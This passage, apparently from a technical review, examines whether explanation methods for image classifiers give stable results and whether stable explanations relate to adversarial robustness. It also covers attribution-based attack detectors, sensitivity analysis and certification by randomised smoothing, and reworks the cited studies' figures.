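For vision transformers, another type of network, the choice of measure could reverse the ranking of two explanation methods. On compressed skin photographs, AttnLRP scored 0.76 for similarity on one transformer, and LibraGrad scored 0.42. Repetto and colleagues also devised a measure that gives credit when important regions lie close together without matching pixel for pixel. On that measure, AttnLRP scored 0.59 and LibraGrad scored 0.79.

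### A property of the model and method together

Since explanation stability depends on the method, its settings and the model, a score for one combination may not apply to another. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue this in their ICML position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They compare claiming that explanations are stable without naming the method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test.

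The evidence comes from three image networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. Each network was saved twice during training, once when only the final classification layer had learned from X-rays and again when all the layers had. The experiment measured how much the explanations changed between the two stages for 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. It therefore covers changes to the model during fine-tuning but does not test explanations under noisy inputs.

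The explanation methods were LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. The score is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights, so a score of 1 means no change.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 ranks first with LayerCAM, DenseNet201 ranks first with Grad-CAM++, and ResNet50V2 ranks last with both. Elangovan and Ting describe this as a complete reversal, but only the top two networks swap places.

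The swap is also less secure than it looks. The averages give rare diseases extra weight, so tuberculosis makes up 53 per cent of each score but only 4 per cent of the test images. The results for each class give a different picture:

| Class | DenseNet201, LayerCAM | InceptionV3, LayerCAM | DenseNet201, Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
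| Pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

The same network ranks first with both methods in four of the five classes, and the order switches only for pneumonia. InceptionV3 leads overall with LayerCAM only because of the tuberculosis class. Without it, DenseNet201 would be slightly ahead with LayerCAM and far ahead with Grad-CAM++. In their statistical test, Elangovan and Ting found that InceptionV3 led by only 0.019 and classified the effect as negligible.

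The sizes of the scores are better evidence for their position. DenseNet201's scores hardly depend on the method, while InceptionV3's score for COVID-19 falls from 0.72 with LayerCAM to 0.40 with Grad-CAM++. A hospital that had tested InceptionV3 with LayerCAM would be wrong to expect equally stable explanations from Grad-CAM++. Both methods use gradients to weight the same layer of the network, so methods with less in common, such as SHAP and LayerCAM, might differ even more. Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two gradient-based methods and one family of networks.

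One of the three objections they answer is that a single method is enough if researchers choose it well. They reply that there is no accepted way to match methods to networks, and that a good score with one method does little to predict the score with another. This is reasonable, though it would not matter to a hospital that always used the method it had tested.

Another objection is that changes in explanations don't matter as long as predictions remain accurate. Elangovan and Ting reply that doctors and regulators expect trustworthy explanations, and that highlighting different regions for the same disease suggests that the model's reasoning is inconsistent. The second point is hard to reconcile with their main claim that explanation stability depends on the method as well as the model. If so, a change in the highlighted regions is not enough to show that the model's reasoning has changed.

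The last objection is that explanation methods measure different things, so we should expect them to disagree. Elangovan and Ting largely accept this and argue that it supports their position, because a result from one method then cannot justify a general claim. They want papers on explanation stability to use at least two methods, and regulators to require developers to name the method they tested.

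They also recommend choosing networks such as DenseNet201, whose explanations are stable with several methods, when accuracy is equal. The experiment gives less support to this advice, because at the first stage InceptionV3 was a much weaker classifier than DenseNet201. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.77, compared with 0.94 for DenseNet201. InceptionV3 had more left to learn, so some of the change in its explanations may just reflect its improvement.

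## Are models with stable explanations harder to attack?

A model whose output changes smoothly around an input should be hard to attack there, and its explanations for nearby inputs should be similar. If so, stable explanations could be a useful sign of robustness. Several studies have tested this link directly, nearly all on image networks.

### Gradient and curvature

Robustness depends on how fast a model's score $f$ changes near an input, while the stability of a gradient explanation depends on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose that near the input $x$ the gradient is never longer than $L$ and never changes by more than $\beta$ per unit of distance. Then for any small change $r$ to the input,

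$$|f(x + r) - f(x)| \le L\,\|r\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\nabla f(x + r) - \nabla f(x)\| \le \beta\,\|r\|$$

A small gradient limits how far the prediction can move, and a small curvature limits how far the explanation can move. Neither property guarantees the other. Classifier B from earlier is linear, so its curvature is zero and its gradient explanation never changes, but a tiny shift in the input is enough to reach its threshold.

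For the opposite case, take a model with one feature, a decision threshold of zero and the score

$$f(x) = 0.5 + 0.001\,\sin(1000x)$$

The score always stays between 0.499 and 0.501, so no attack can change the decision. But the gradient, which serves as the explanation, is $\cos(1000x)$, so it reverses from 1 to −1 as $x$ rises from 0 to about 0.003.

A small gradient limits how much the explanation can change, because two gradients of length $L$ or less cannot differ by more than $2L$. But feature rankings depend on the gradient's direction, and a change $r$ to the input can turn the gradient by an angle of roughly $\beta\|r\| / \|\nabla f(x)\|$, so shorter gradients are easier to turn. If two models have the same margin and curvature, the one with the smaller gradient is harder to attack but may have a less stable ranking.

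The two properties could still go together in practice, since training methods that smooth a model often reduce both its gradient and its curvature. A correlation between robustness and explanation stability might then come from the training method and might disappear among models trained differently.

### When an attack has to change the explanation

For some explanation methods, a connection between stable explanations and robustness to attack is guaranteed. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) considers methods whose attributions for a class add up to the model's score for that class. These include class activation mapping (CAM), the simpler method that GradCAM generalises, and Integrated Gradients when the baseline has a score of about zero.

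Suppose an attack replaces the input $x$ with $x'$ and so changes the predicted class from $y$ to $y'$. The score for $y'$ has to overtake the score for $y$, and the attributions have to account for the difference. If $I_c$ is the explanation for class $c$ and $f_c$ is its score, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|I_y(x) - I_y(x')\|_1 + \|I_{y'}(x) - I_{y'}(x')\|_1\Big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

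where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The right-hand side is half of the original class's lead. If no nearby input changes the two explanations by at least this much, no nearby attack can succeed.

So one kind of explanation stability does imply robustness. Testing for it requires a method whose attributions add up to the score, explanations for both classes, and a comparison of the total change in attributions with the gap between the two classes' scores. Comparing feature rankings would not be enough, because rankings leave out the sizes of the attributions.

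Classifiers A and B show how small the guaranteed change in the explanation can be. The attack that brings A to its threshold lowers each of the 10,000 features by 0.005. This changes each Integrated Gradients attribution by 0.00005, or 0.5 in total, which is exactly the minimum that the inequality allows. Each attribution changes by only 1 per cent, and the ranking stays the same. For B, the change is 0.01 per cent. Someone looking at the explanation would be unlikely to notice either attack.

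A large change in the explanation doesn't imply that the model is easy to attack, either. In the two-marker model from earlier, the repeat blood test reversed the Integrated Gradients explanation but left the score the same.

Boopathy and colleagues tested the inequality by searching for altered images that fooled a network while changing its explanations as little as possible. The search could keep the change in explanation small when they measured it only for the true class. When they instead summed the absolute differences in the explanations for both the true class and the wrongly predicted class, the total stayed large, even when the search was allowed to alter the image more.

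They then trained networks with a penalty on changes in the explanations, without directly penalising errors on attacked images. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, the networks became robust and withstood large perturbations better than networks from leading adversarial training methods. This is the strongest evidence of a link between stable explanations and robustness. The inequality may also explain why the training worked. Because the attributions add up to the scores, penalising changes in the attributions also penalises changes in the scores. Training for stable rankings, or for the stability of some other explanation method, might not have the same effect.

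Adversarial training can make explanations more stable. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites two results. Yeh and colleagues found that the gradient explanations of an adversarially trained network were less sensitive to changes in the input, and Chalasani and colleagues proved results about the stability of attributions for adversarially trained logistic regression.

It is easy to see why the two would be connected in a linear model. If an attacker can change each feature by at most $\epsilon$, the score can fall by at most

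$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_d|)$$

where the $w_i$ are the model's weights. The Integrated Gradients attribution for feature $i$ changes by $w_i$ times the change in that feature, so the total absolute change in the explanation has exactly the same limit. Adversarial training penalises a large value of this sum relative to the margin. But A and B have the same weights and therefore the same limit, so explanation stability alone cannot tell them apart.

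### Robust networks and clearer saliency maps

Researchers had also noticed that the saliency maps of robust networks look more like the original image, while those of ordinary networks often look like noise. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured this resemblance as the alignment between an image and its gradient:

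$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

In a linear model with no constant term, $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and the gradient is $w$, so the alignment is $|f(x)|/\|w\|$. This is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, so alignment equals robustness. Etmann and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with no constant terms, using the difference between two class scores and a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary.

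With a constant term, alignment no longer equals robustness. At the input where every feature is 0.5, A and B both have an alignment of 50, but A's robustness is 0.5 and B's is 0.005.

To test the relationship in real networks, they trained 16 models on handwritten digits and fine-tuned seven on ImageNet. They penalised the length of the loss gradient during training, varying the strength of the penalty between models. They then attacked 1,000 images per model. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. On the digits, it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, the linear theory did not always hold, and the connection was stronger in models that were closer to linear.

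Alignment measures how much a map resembles the image, not how much the map changes when the image does, so these results concern explanation stability only indirectly. All the models for each dataset also came from one training method, whose penalty may have increased both robustness and alignment. If so, one would be a poor predictor of the other in models trained another way. Etmann and colleagues point out that alignment also depends on how the images are encoded, so shifting all the pixel values can change it.

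*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used saliency maps during training to imitate adversarial perturbations. Robustness improved on four image datasets, and finer and stronger maps improved it more. This also supports a link between robustness and the quality of saliency maps, which is different from their stability.

The link may be weaker outside image classification. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, notes that adversarial training often gives image models features that people find easier to interpret, but that it can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data.

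### Can explanation stability change on its own?

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, argue that classification robustness and explanation robustness are not inherently linked. To test an explanation, they choose an image and a target image, then search for a small change to the first that makes its attribution map resemble the target's. They measure the squared distance between the two maps before and after the search, and count the explanation as harder to attack if the final distance is large. Their CIFAR-10 test used 150 images, which give 22,350 pairs.

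The first experiment used networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for ordinary and attacked images. A weight sets the strength of the penalty. The distances in the table are in units of $10^{-7}$, and the last column shows the final distance divided by the starting one.

| TRADES weight | Accuracy under attack | Starting distance | Final distance | Share of distance left |
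|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 23.57% | 16.6 | 10.6 | 64% |
| 1 | 28.31% | 17.3 | 10.9 | 63% |
| 5 | 33.98% | 18.3 | 11.5 | 63% |
| 10 | 34.87% | 18.6 | 11.6 | 62% |

The attack on the explanation was about equally successful against every network, in proportion to the starting distance. The final distance rises by 87 per cent as robustness improves, but the starting distance, measured before the attack, already rises by 80 per cent. Chen and colleagues point out that the attack removes more distance from the robust networks, about 7.1 compared with 4.2, but this comparison is misleading because those networks had more distance to remove.

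The second experiment added a term to adversarial training. The term measures how much an attribution map changes when random noise is added to the image. A positive weight on the term penalises such changes, and a negative weight rewards them. The table shows the results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Starting distance | Final distance | Share of distance left |
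|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 64.9% | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 41% |
| With penalty on map changes | 64.9% | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| With reward for map changes | 64.6% | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 40% |

The three networks are about equally robust, but the largest final distance is six times the smallest. Chen and colleagues conclude that training can change explanation stability without affecting robustness. Oddly, by their measure, the network they trained to keep its maps constant has the least stable explanations, and the one they trained to let its maps vary has the most stable.

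The problem is probably that the distance depends on how concentrated the maps are. Suppose two maps each spread a total attribution of 1 evenly over $k$ pixels, with no pixels in common. The squared distance between them is $2/k$, so halving the number of pixels in each map would double it, even if an attacker could change the maps just as easily.

Chen and colleagues' saliency maps fit this account. The penalty spread importance over more pixels, while the reward concentrated it on fewer. Chen and colleagues attribute the large final distances to large starting distances. A more direct test would measure how far an attack moves a map from its original position.

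Explanation stability, measured by the share of distance left, hardly differed between these three networks, so they offer little test of whether robustness follows it. The results for a larger network, ResNet18, are more informative. As expected, the explanation attack left 67 per cent of the distance after training with the penalty and 52 per cent after training with the reward. Accuracy under attack was almost the same, at 29.7 and 29.3 per cent. But the model trained with the reward classified only 39 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the other, so the two differed in much more than their explanations.

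Some of the robustness figures are also doubtful. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the adversarially trained convolutional network was 62.9 per cent accurate without an attack and 74.0 per cent accurate under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest attack cannot exceed 62.9 per cent. At least for this dataset, the attack did not measure robustness properly.

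The gradient and curvature formulas show that stable explanations and resistance to attack can each occur without the other. The experiments of Chen and colleagues are consistent with this, but their measure depends too much on how concentrated the maps are for us to judge how strong the correlation usually is.

### Can odd attributions reveal an attacked input?

Explanations might still help identify individual inputs that someone has tampered with. A detector based on them doesn't make the model itself more robust, but it could reject a suspicious input or refer it to a person.

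ML-LOO, a detection method by Yang and colleagues, first uses Occlusion to compute attributions for the probability of the predicted class. They found that these attributions were more spread out for attacked images than for ordinary ones. The simplest version of the detector measures the gap between the attributions' 25th and 75th percentiles and flags an image if the gap is too large.

The extra spread may largely reflect low confidence. If a model converts a score to a probability $p$ with the logistic function, a small change $\Delta s$ in the score changes the probability by about

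$$p(1 - p)\,\Delta s$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the predicted probability $p$ is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Removing the same pixel can therefore seem 25 times as important near the decision boundary, where many attacks stop, as it does when $p$ is 0.99. The simple detector does poorly against attacks that continue until the model is confident in the wrong label.

To handle confident errors, the full version of ML-LOO also calculates attributions for units in the network's middle layers. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 attacked and 1,000 ordinary images then combines the spreads. The table shows how often ML-LOO detected the Carlini–Wagner attack at two false-alarm rates. The AUC here measures how well the detector separates attacked images from ordinary ones, and 0.5 is again chance.

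| Images and network | AUC | Detected with 1% false alarms | Detected with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 1.000 | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 88% |

All the AUCs are above 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detection rate falls from 98 to 7 per cent. Even the 86 per cent detection rate may be of limited use when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images are attacks, the detector catches 86 and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8 per cent of its warnings are correct.

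*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) uses explanation stability more directly. Its detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's class scores and the Integrated Gradients explanation change. It flags the image if either change falls outside its normal range, which is set by thresholds learned from 5,000 ordinary images.

Whether attacked images had more or less stable explanations than ordinary ones depended on the dataset. On handwritten digits, noise changed the scores and explanations of attacked images more than those of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it changed them less, so an unusually stable explanation was a sign of attack rather than safety. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that attacks on more complex images can push them far from the decision boundary, into regions where noise has little effect.

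PASA's average AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 across six combinations of dataset and network. With thresholds set for 1 per cent false alarms, it detected 82 per cent of Carlini–Wagner attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, 7 per cent on another CIFAR-10 network and 2 per cent on the digits. These tests limited how much an attack could change any one pixel. When the limit instead applied to the overall size of the change across the image, the AUC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet was only 0.59.

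Setting the thresholds requires no attack examples, which is an advantage over ML-LOO. However, the researchers chose the noise level by trying several and keeping the one that detected attacks best, so the detector still relies on some knowledge of the attacks it will face.

It is also unclear how much the explanations add to the scores. On one CIFAR-10 network, the change in scores was a better detector than the change in explanations. On the ResNet, the change in explanations did almost as well alone as the two combined. On ImageNet, the combination was clearly better than either alone.

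Bhusal and colleagues also tested PASA on tabular data, with a neural network that detects intrusions from records of network traffic. PASA's AUC was at least 0.97 for all five attacks. They caution that these attacks altered the recorded features directly, and that the altered records might be impossible to produce with real traffic.

Such detectors sometimes perform worse in later tests. Bhusal and colleagues tested a simple version of ML-LOO that uses only the output layer and replaces Occlusion with Integrated Gradients. Its average AUC was 0.90 on the digits but 0.51 and 0.61 on the two CIFAR-10 networks, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

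*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) re-tested AmI, a 2018 detector of adversarial examples for face recognition. AmI finds the units in a network that respond to features such as eyes and noses, then strengthens them and weakens the others. If this changes the predicted identity, AmI flags the image, on the assumption that the original prediction did not rest on recognisable features.

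The original paper reported detection rates of 85 to 98 per cent. With the default settings, Ma and Ye obtained 19 to 66 per cent. They could match the published figures only by tuning one setting separately for most of the attacks, which a defender could not do without knowing the attack in advance. The results also varied with the operating system and the software library.

The original tests contained only attacked images, so they could not reveal false alarms. Ma and Ye tried a detector setting that caught all 1,320 altered images that fooled the face-recognition model. It also flagged 4,948 (92 per cent) of the 5,385 images that the model still classified correctly, so it did little better than flagging every image.

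### Attackers who know about the detector

An input can mislead a classifier while its attribution map looks ordinary, so a detector that relies on these maps needs testing against attackers who know how it works. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* that such inputs seldom also fool other types of explanation method.

Bhusal and colleagues ran such a test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. They designed attacks to keep the explanation, the class scores, or both close to those of the original image. Every version of the attack fooled the classifier on all 1,000 images.

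| What the attacker tries to keep similar | Detector's AUC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.07 seconds |
| Explanation | 0.75 | 26 seconds |
| Class scores | 0.76 | 0.3 seconds |
| Both | 0.69 | 28 seconds |

The detector still did better than chance and better than four other detectors, whose AUCs on the same images were between 0.35 and 0.59. If anything, this comparison favours the other detectors, because the attack was designed to evade PASA.

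Hiding the change in the explanation was difficult. When the attacker targeted only the explanation, the important regions before and after the attack overlapped by just 43 per cent. This fits the inequality of Boopathy and colleagues, since Integrated Gradients attributions must account for the change in the scores. The extra computing time might deter an attacker who wants to alter millions of images, but 28 seconds is a short wait for one who needs to alter a single medical scan.

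## What does sensitivity analysis add?

A consistency check compares explanations of a model, whereas sensitivity analysis changes the model's inputs and records the effect on its output. Sensitivity analysis can therefore test stability and robustness directly. Whether it does so depends on how the researcher chooses the changes and what they record.

Researchers developed sensitivity analysis in the 1970s and 1980s for computer simulations, and the European Union now requires it for policy assessment. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, argue that methods for interpreting machine-learning models are a form of sensitivity analysis. This seems right, since a saliency map is a derivative, and LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered inputs. But these methods condense the results into one number per feature, and a consistency check compares only those numbers.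 For example, LIME may have run the model on many altered copies of a patient's record, but its explanation doesn't include how many of them received a different label.

### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest form of sensitivity analysis is the derivative of the model's score at a single input. A researcher can also change one feature by a larger amount and hold the rest fixed, but this leaves most combinations of feature values untested.

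Morris's method reduces this problem by starting from many different inputs. The researcher picks a random input, changes one feature by a step $\Delta$, then changes the next feature without undoing the first, and continues until every feature has changed once. Each step gives an "elementary effect":

$$EE_i = \frac{f(x + \Delta e_i) - f(x)}{\Delta}$$

Here $x$ is the input just before the step, and $e_i$ means that only feature $i$ changes. Repeating the process from $R$ starting points gives $R$ effects for each feature. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains that the usual next step is to plot the mean of each feature's effects against their standard deviation. If both are near zero, the feature has little influence. A large mean with a small standard deviation suggests a roughly linear effect. A large standard deviation means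 the effect depends on the starting point, because the model is curved or the feature interacts with others.

*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) states that the method needs $R(d+1)$ model runs for $d$ features. The paper also describes a related approach that averages derivatives over the whole input range.

### Interactions and Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the model's output. If the features vary independently over their ranges, the first-order index of feature $i$ is

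$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_i]\big)}{\text{Var}\big(f(x)\big)}$$

The inner average holds feature $i$ fixed and averages the output over all the other features. The outer variance measures how much this average changes as feature $i$ varies. $S_i$ is therefore the share of the variance that comes from feature $i$ alone. The total index also includes the feature's interactions:

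$$T_i = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{all features except } x_i]\big)}{\text{Var}\big(f(x)\big)}$$

Suppose that $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and that both features vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The output has a variance of 1/9. If $x_1$ is fixed at any value, the average output is zero because positive and negative values of $x_2$ cancel out, so the first-order index of $x_1$ is zero. If $x_2$ is fixed, the average output is also zero, so $x_2$ explains none of the variance on its own and the total index of $x_1$ is 1. The two indices are the same for $x_2$, and all of the variance comes from the interaction.

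| Measure | Result for each feature |
|---|---|
| Derivative at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ | 0 |
| Changing the feature alone, starting from $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ | 0 |
| Morris, mean effect | 0 |
| Morris, standard deviation of effects | 0.58 |
| Sobol, first-order index | 0 |
| Sobol, total index | 1 |

A researcher who used only the first two measures would conclude that neither feature matters. Morris's method detects the interaction through the standard deviation, and the total Sobol index measures its full size.

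Sobol indices, however, require many model runs. The number grows as $r(p+2)$, where $p$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of random samples for each (*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, 2026). For 12 inputs, *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) gives a minimum of 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as Morris's method needs. Di Martino and Delmastro reverse this comparison, describing Morris's method as very computationally demanding and variance decomposition, the basis of Sobol indices, as a less demanding alternative.

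*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) treats screening as a coarse way to sort many inputs, and indices such as Sobol's as a way to measure their importance. Analysts often start with a screening method that needs few model runs, then calculate Sobol indices only for the features that seem to matter. For a model with 10,000 features, screening with ten Morris paths would take about 100,000 runs, and Sobol indices with $r = 1{,}000$ would take about 10 million.

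None of these measures can distinguish classifiers A and B, the two linear models from earlier that differ only in their constant terms. For both models, every derivative and elementary effect of the score is 0.01, and every Sobol index is 1/10,000. The constant term does not affect these values, just as it did not affect the feature attributions. Sensitivity analysis of this kind supports claims about which features influence the score, but to learn about stability or robustness, a researcher has to check whether the decision changes.

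### Repeated noise trials

A noise trial adds random noise to an input and checks whether the model's label changes. If the label changes in $k$ of $n$ trials, $k/n$ estimates the failure rate, which is one minus the stability at that input.

Noise trials quickly show that classifier B's decision is unstable. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per feature changes the decision 46 per cent of the time, so 3,000 trials would produce about 1,380 changes. Even a run of ten trials would miss the instability in only about one of every 500 runs.

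Classifier A would almost certainly keep its decision in all 3,000 trials. This doesn't prove that its failure rate is zero. If the failure rate is $\mu$, the probability of seeing no changes in $n$ independent trials is $(1 - \mu)^n$. A rate high enough to make this probability less than 5 per cent is implausible, which gives an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

$$\mu \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

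For 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. A's true failure rate is about 1 in $10^{23}$, but the trials cannot show this. The researcher would need about three million trials without a change to bring the limit down to even one in a million.

The limit also applies only to the noise that the researcher used. These trials gave each feature its own independent noise. If all 10,000 features instead came from sensors that share a calibration error, which adds the same random amount to every reading, the errors would no longer cancel out. A shared error with a standard deviation of only 0.005, a tenth of the earlier noise level, changes A's decision 16 per cent of the time. A hospital that tested A with independent noise could therefore badly misjudge A's stability in practice.

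How the researcher divides the trials among patients also matters. One trial on each of 3,000 patients would bound only the average failure rate, which can be low even if a few patients have scores very close to the threshold.

### Worst-case search

A worst-case search looks for the most damaging change within a size limit. One of the simplest versions is the fast gradient sign method, which makes a single change to the input:

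$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla L(x)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with 1, −1 or 0, so every feature moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. For classifiers A and B, this is the coordinated shift described earlier, which changes A's decision if $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.005 and B's if it exceeds 0.00005. One gradient calculation finds a weakness in A that 3,000 noise trials would miss.

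Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. This makes no difference for a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere, but it can matter a lot for a curved one.

If a search finds a change to the input that changes the model's label, the model is not robust to changes of that size, and anyone can verify this by running it on the altered input. The size of the change is also an upper limit on the input's distance to the decision boundary. But a failed search doesn't show that other attacks would fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that many defences seemed to work until researchers tried stronger attacks.

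A search can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose a developer multiplies A's weights and constant term by 1,000. Every decision stays the same, but the score at our input rises from 0.5 to 500. If the software uses the logistic function to convert this score to a probability, the result is so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss is then zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the input unchanged. The model seems to resist the attack, but lowering each feature by slightly more than 0.005 would still change its decision. Researchers call this kind of problem gradient masking.

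Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019 to help researchers avoid such mistakes. It recommends using several different attacks, adapting them to the defence and checking that each has run for long enough. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a popular tool that follows much of this advice. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow the gradients of different loss functions, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one makes random changes without using gradients.

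### Results from robustness benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to rank image classifiers trained to resist attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench listed, dating from 2018 to 2024. The last column of the table compares their accuracy on unaltered images with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

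| Images and size limit | Models | Average accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value changes by up to 8 out of 255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value changes by up to 8 out of 255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
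| ImageNet, each pixel value changes by up to 4 out of 255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

In the first row, the most robust model was 93.6 per cent accurate without an attack and 75.3 per cent accurate under attack, so even this model lost about a fifth of its correct predictions. The true accuracy under attack could be lower, since a stronger attack might find errors that AutoAttack missed.

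The last column is less certain than the others. Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 of the models and used a related network for another 94. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points.

A good result against one kind of attack may not carry over to another. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted only the worst result across the attacks, accuracy was lower than random guessing. *Auto-ART* also notes that TRADES, the form of adversarial training that Chen and colleagues used, can cause gradient masking with some settings.

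### Certification by randomised smoothing

A certificate is a guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter a prediction. Randomised smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues studied, can provide one for a classifier of any design. It turns the original classifier into a smoothed one, which labels an input by running the original on many noisy copies of it and returning the most common label.

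Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the second most common. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the input with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. With two labels, this simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

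The proof considers every classifier that gives the original label to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and asks which one an attacker could defeat with the smallest change. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of length $\ell$ lowers the share to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\ell}{\sigma}\right)$$

The share stays above one half as long as $\ell < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Any other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee applies to all of them.

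In practice, the researcher has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. If all $n$ noisy copies receive the same label, the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence is $0.05^{1/n}$. For classifier A, the 3,000 noise trials give a lower limit of about 0.999, and the certified radius is

$$0.05 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.999) \approx 0.155$$

The true distance to A's boundary is 0.5, so the certificate is correct but covers less than a third of that distance. If all 10,000 features fall by the same amount, the certificate guarantees an unchanged decision for drops below about 0.0015 per feature, while the true limit is 0.005.

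| Test | Classifier A | Classifier B | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives, Morris's method and Sobol indices | Same as B | Same as A | Each feature's influence on the score |
| 3,000 noise trials | No changes, so a failure rate of at most 0.1% | About 1,380 changes, or 46% | Stability under this noise |
| Worst-case search | Finds a change of length just above 0.5 | Finds a change of length just above 0.005 | An upper limit on robustness |
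| Certificate from the same number of trials | 0.155 | About 0.003 | A lower limit on robustness |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.005 | |

More trials would increase A's certified radius only slowly. With three million trials instead of 3,000, it would rise from 0.155 to about 0.24. Raising the noise to a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier estimate of A's distance, would be much more effective. About 19 of 3,000 trials would then change A's decision, but the certified radius would be about 0.47.

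For a linear classifier with two labels, the smoothed version makes the same decisions as the original, so these certificates apply to A and B themselves, but this is not true in general. Suppose a model uses one feature and predicts disease for any value above 0.5, except that it wrongly predicts no disease between 0.801 and 0.802. For a patient with a value of 0.8, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 lands in that band about 0.8 per cent of the time, which gives the smoothed model a certified radius of about 0.12. But the original model changes its prediction after a shift of just over 0.001, so a hospital that certified the smoothed model and then used the original would have no guarantee.

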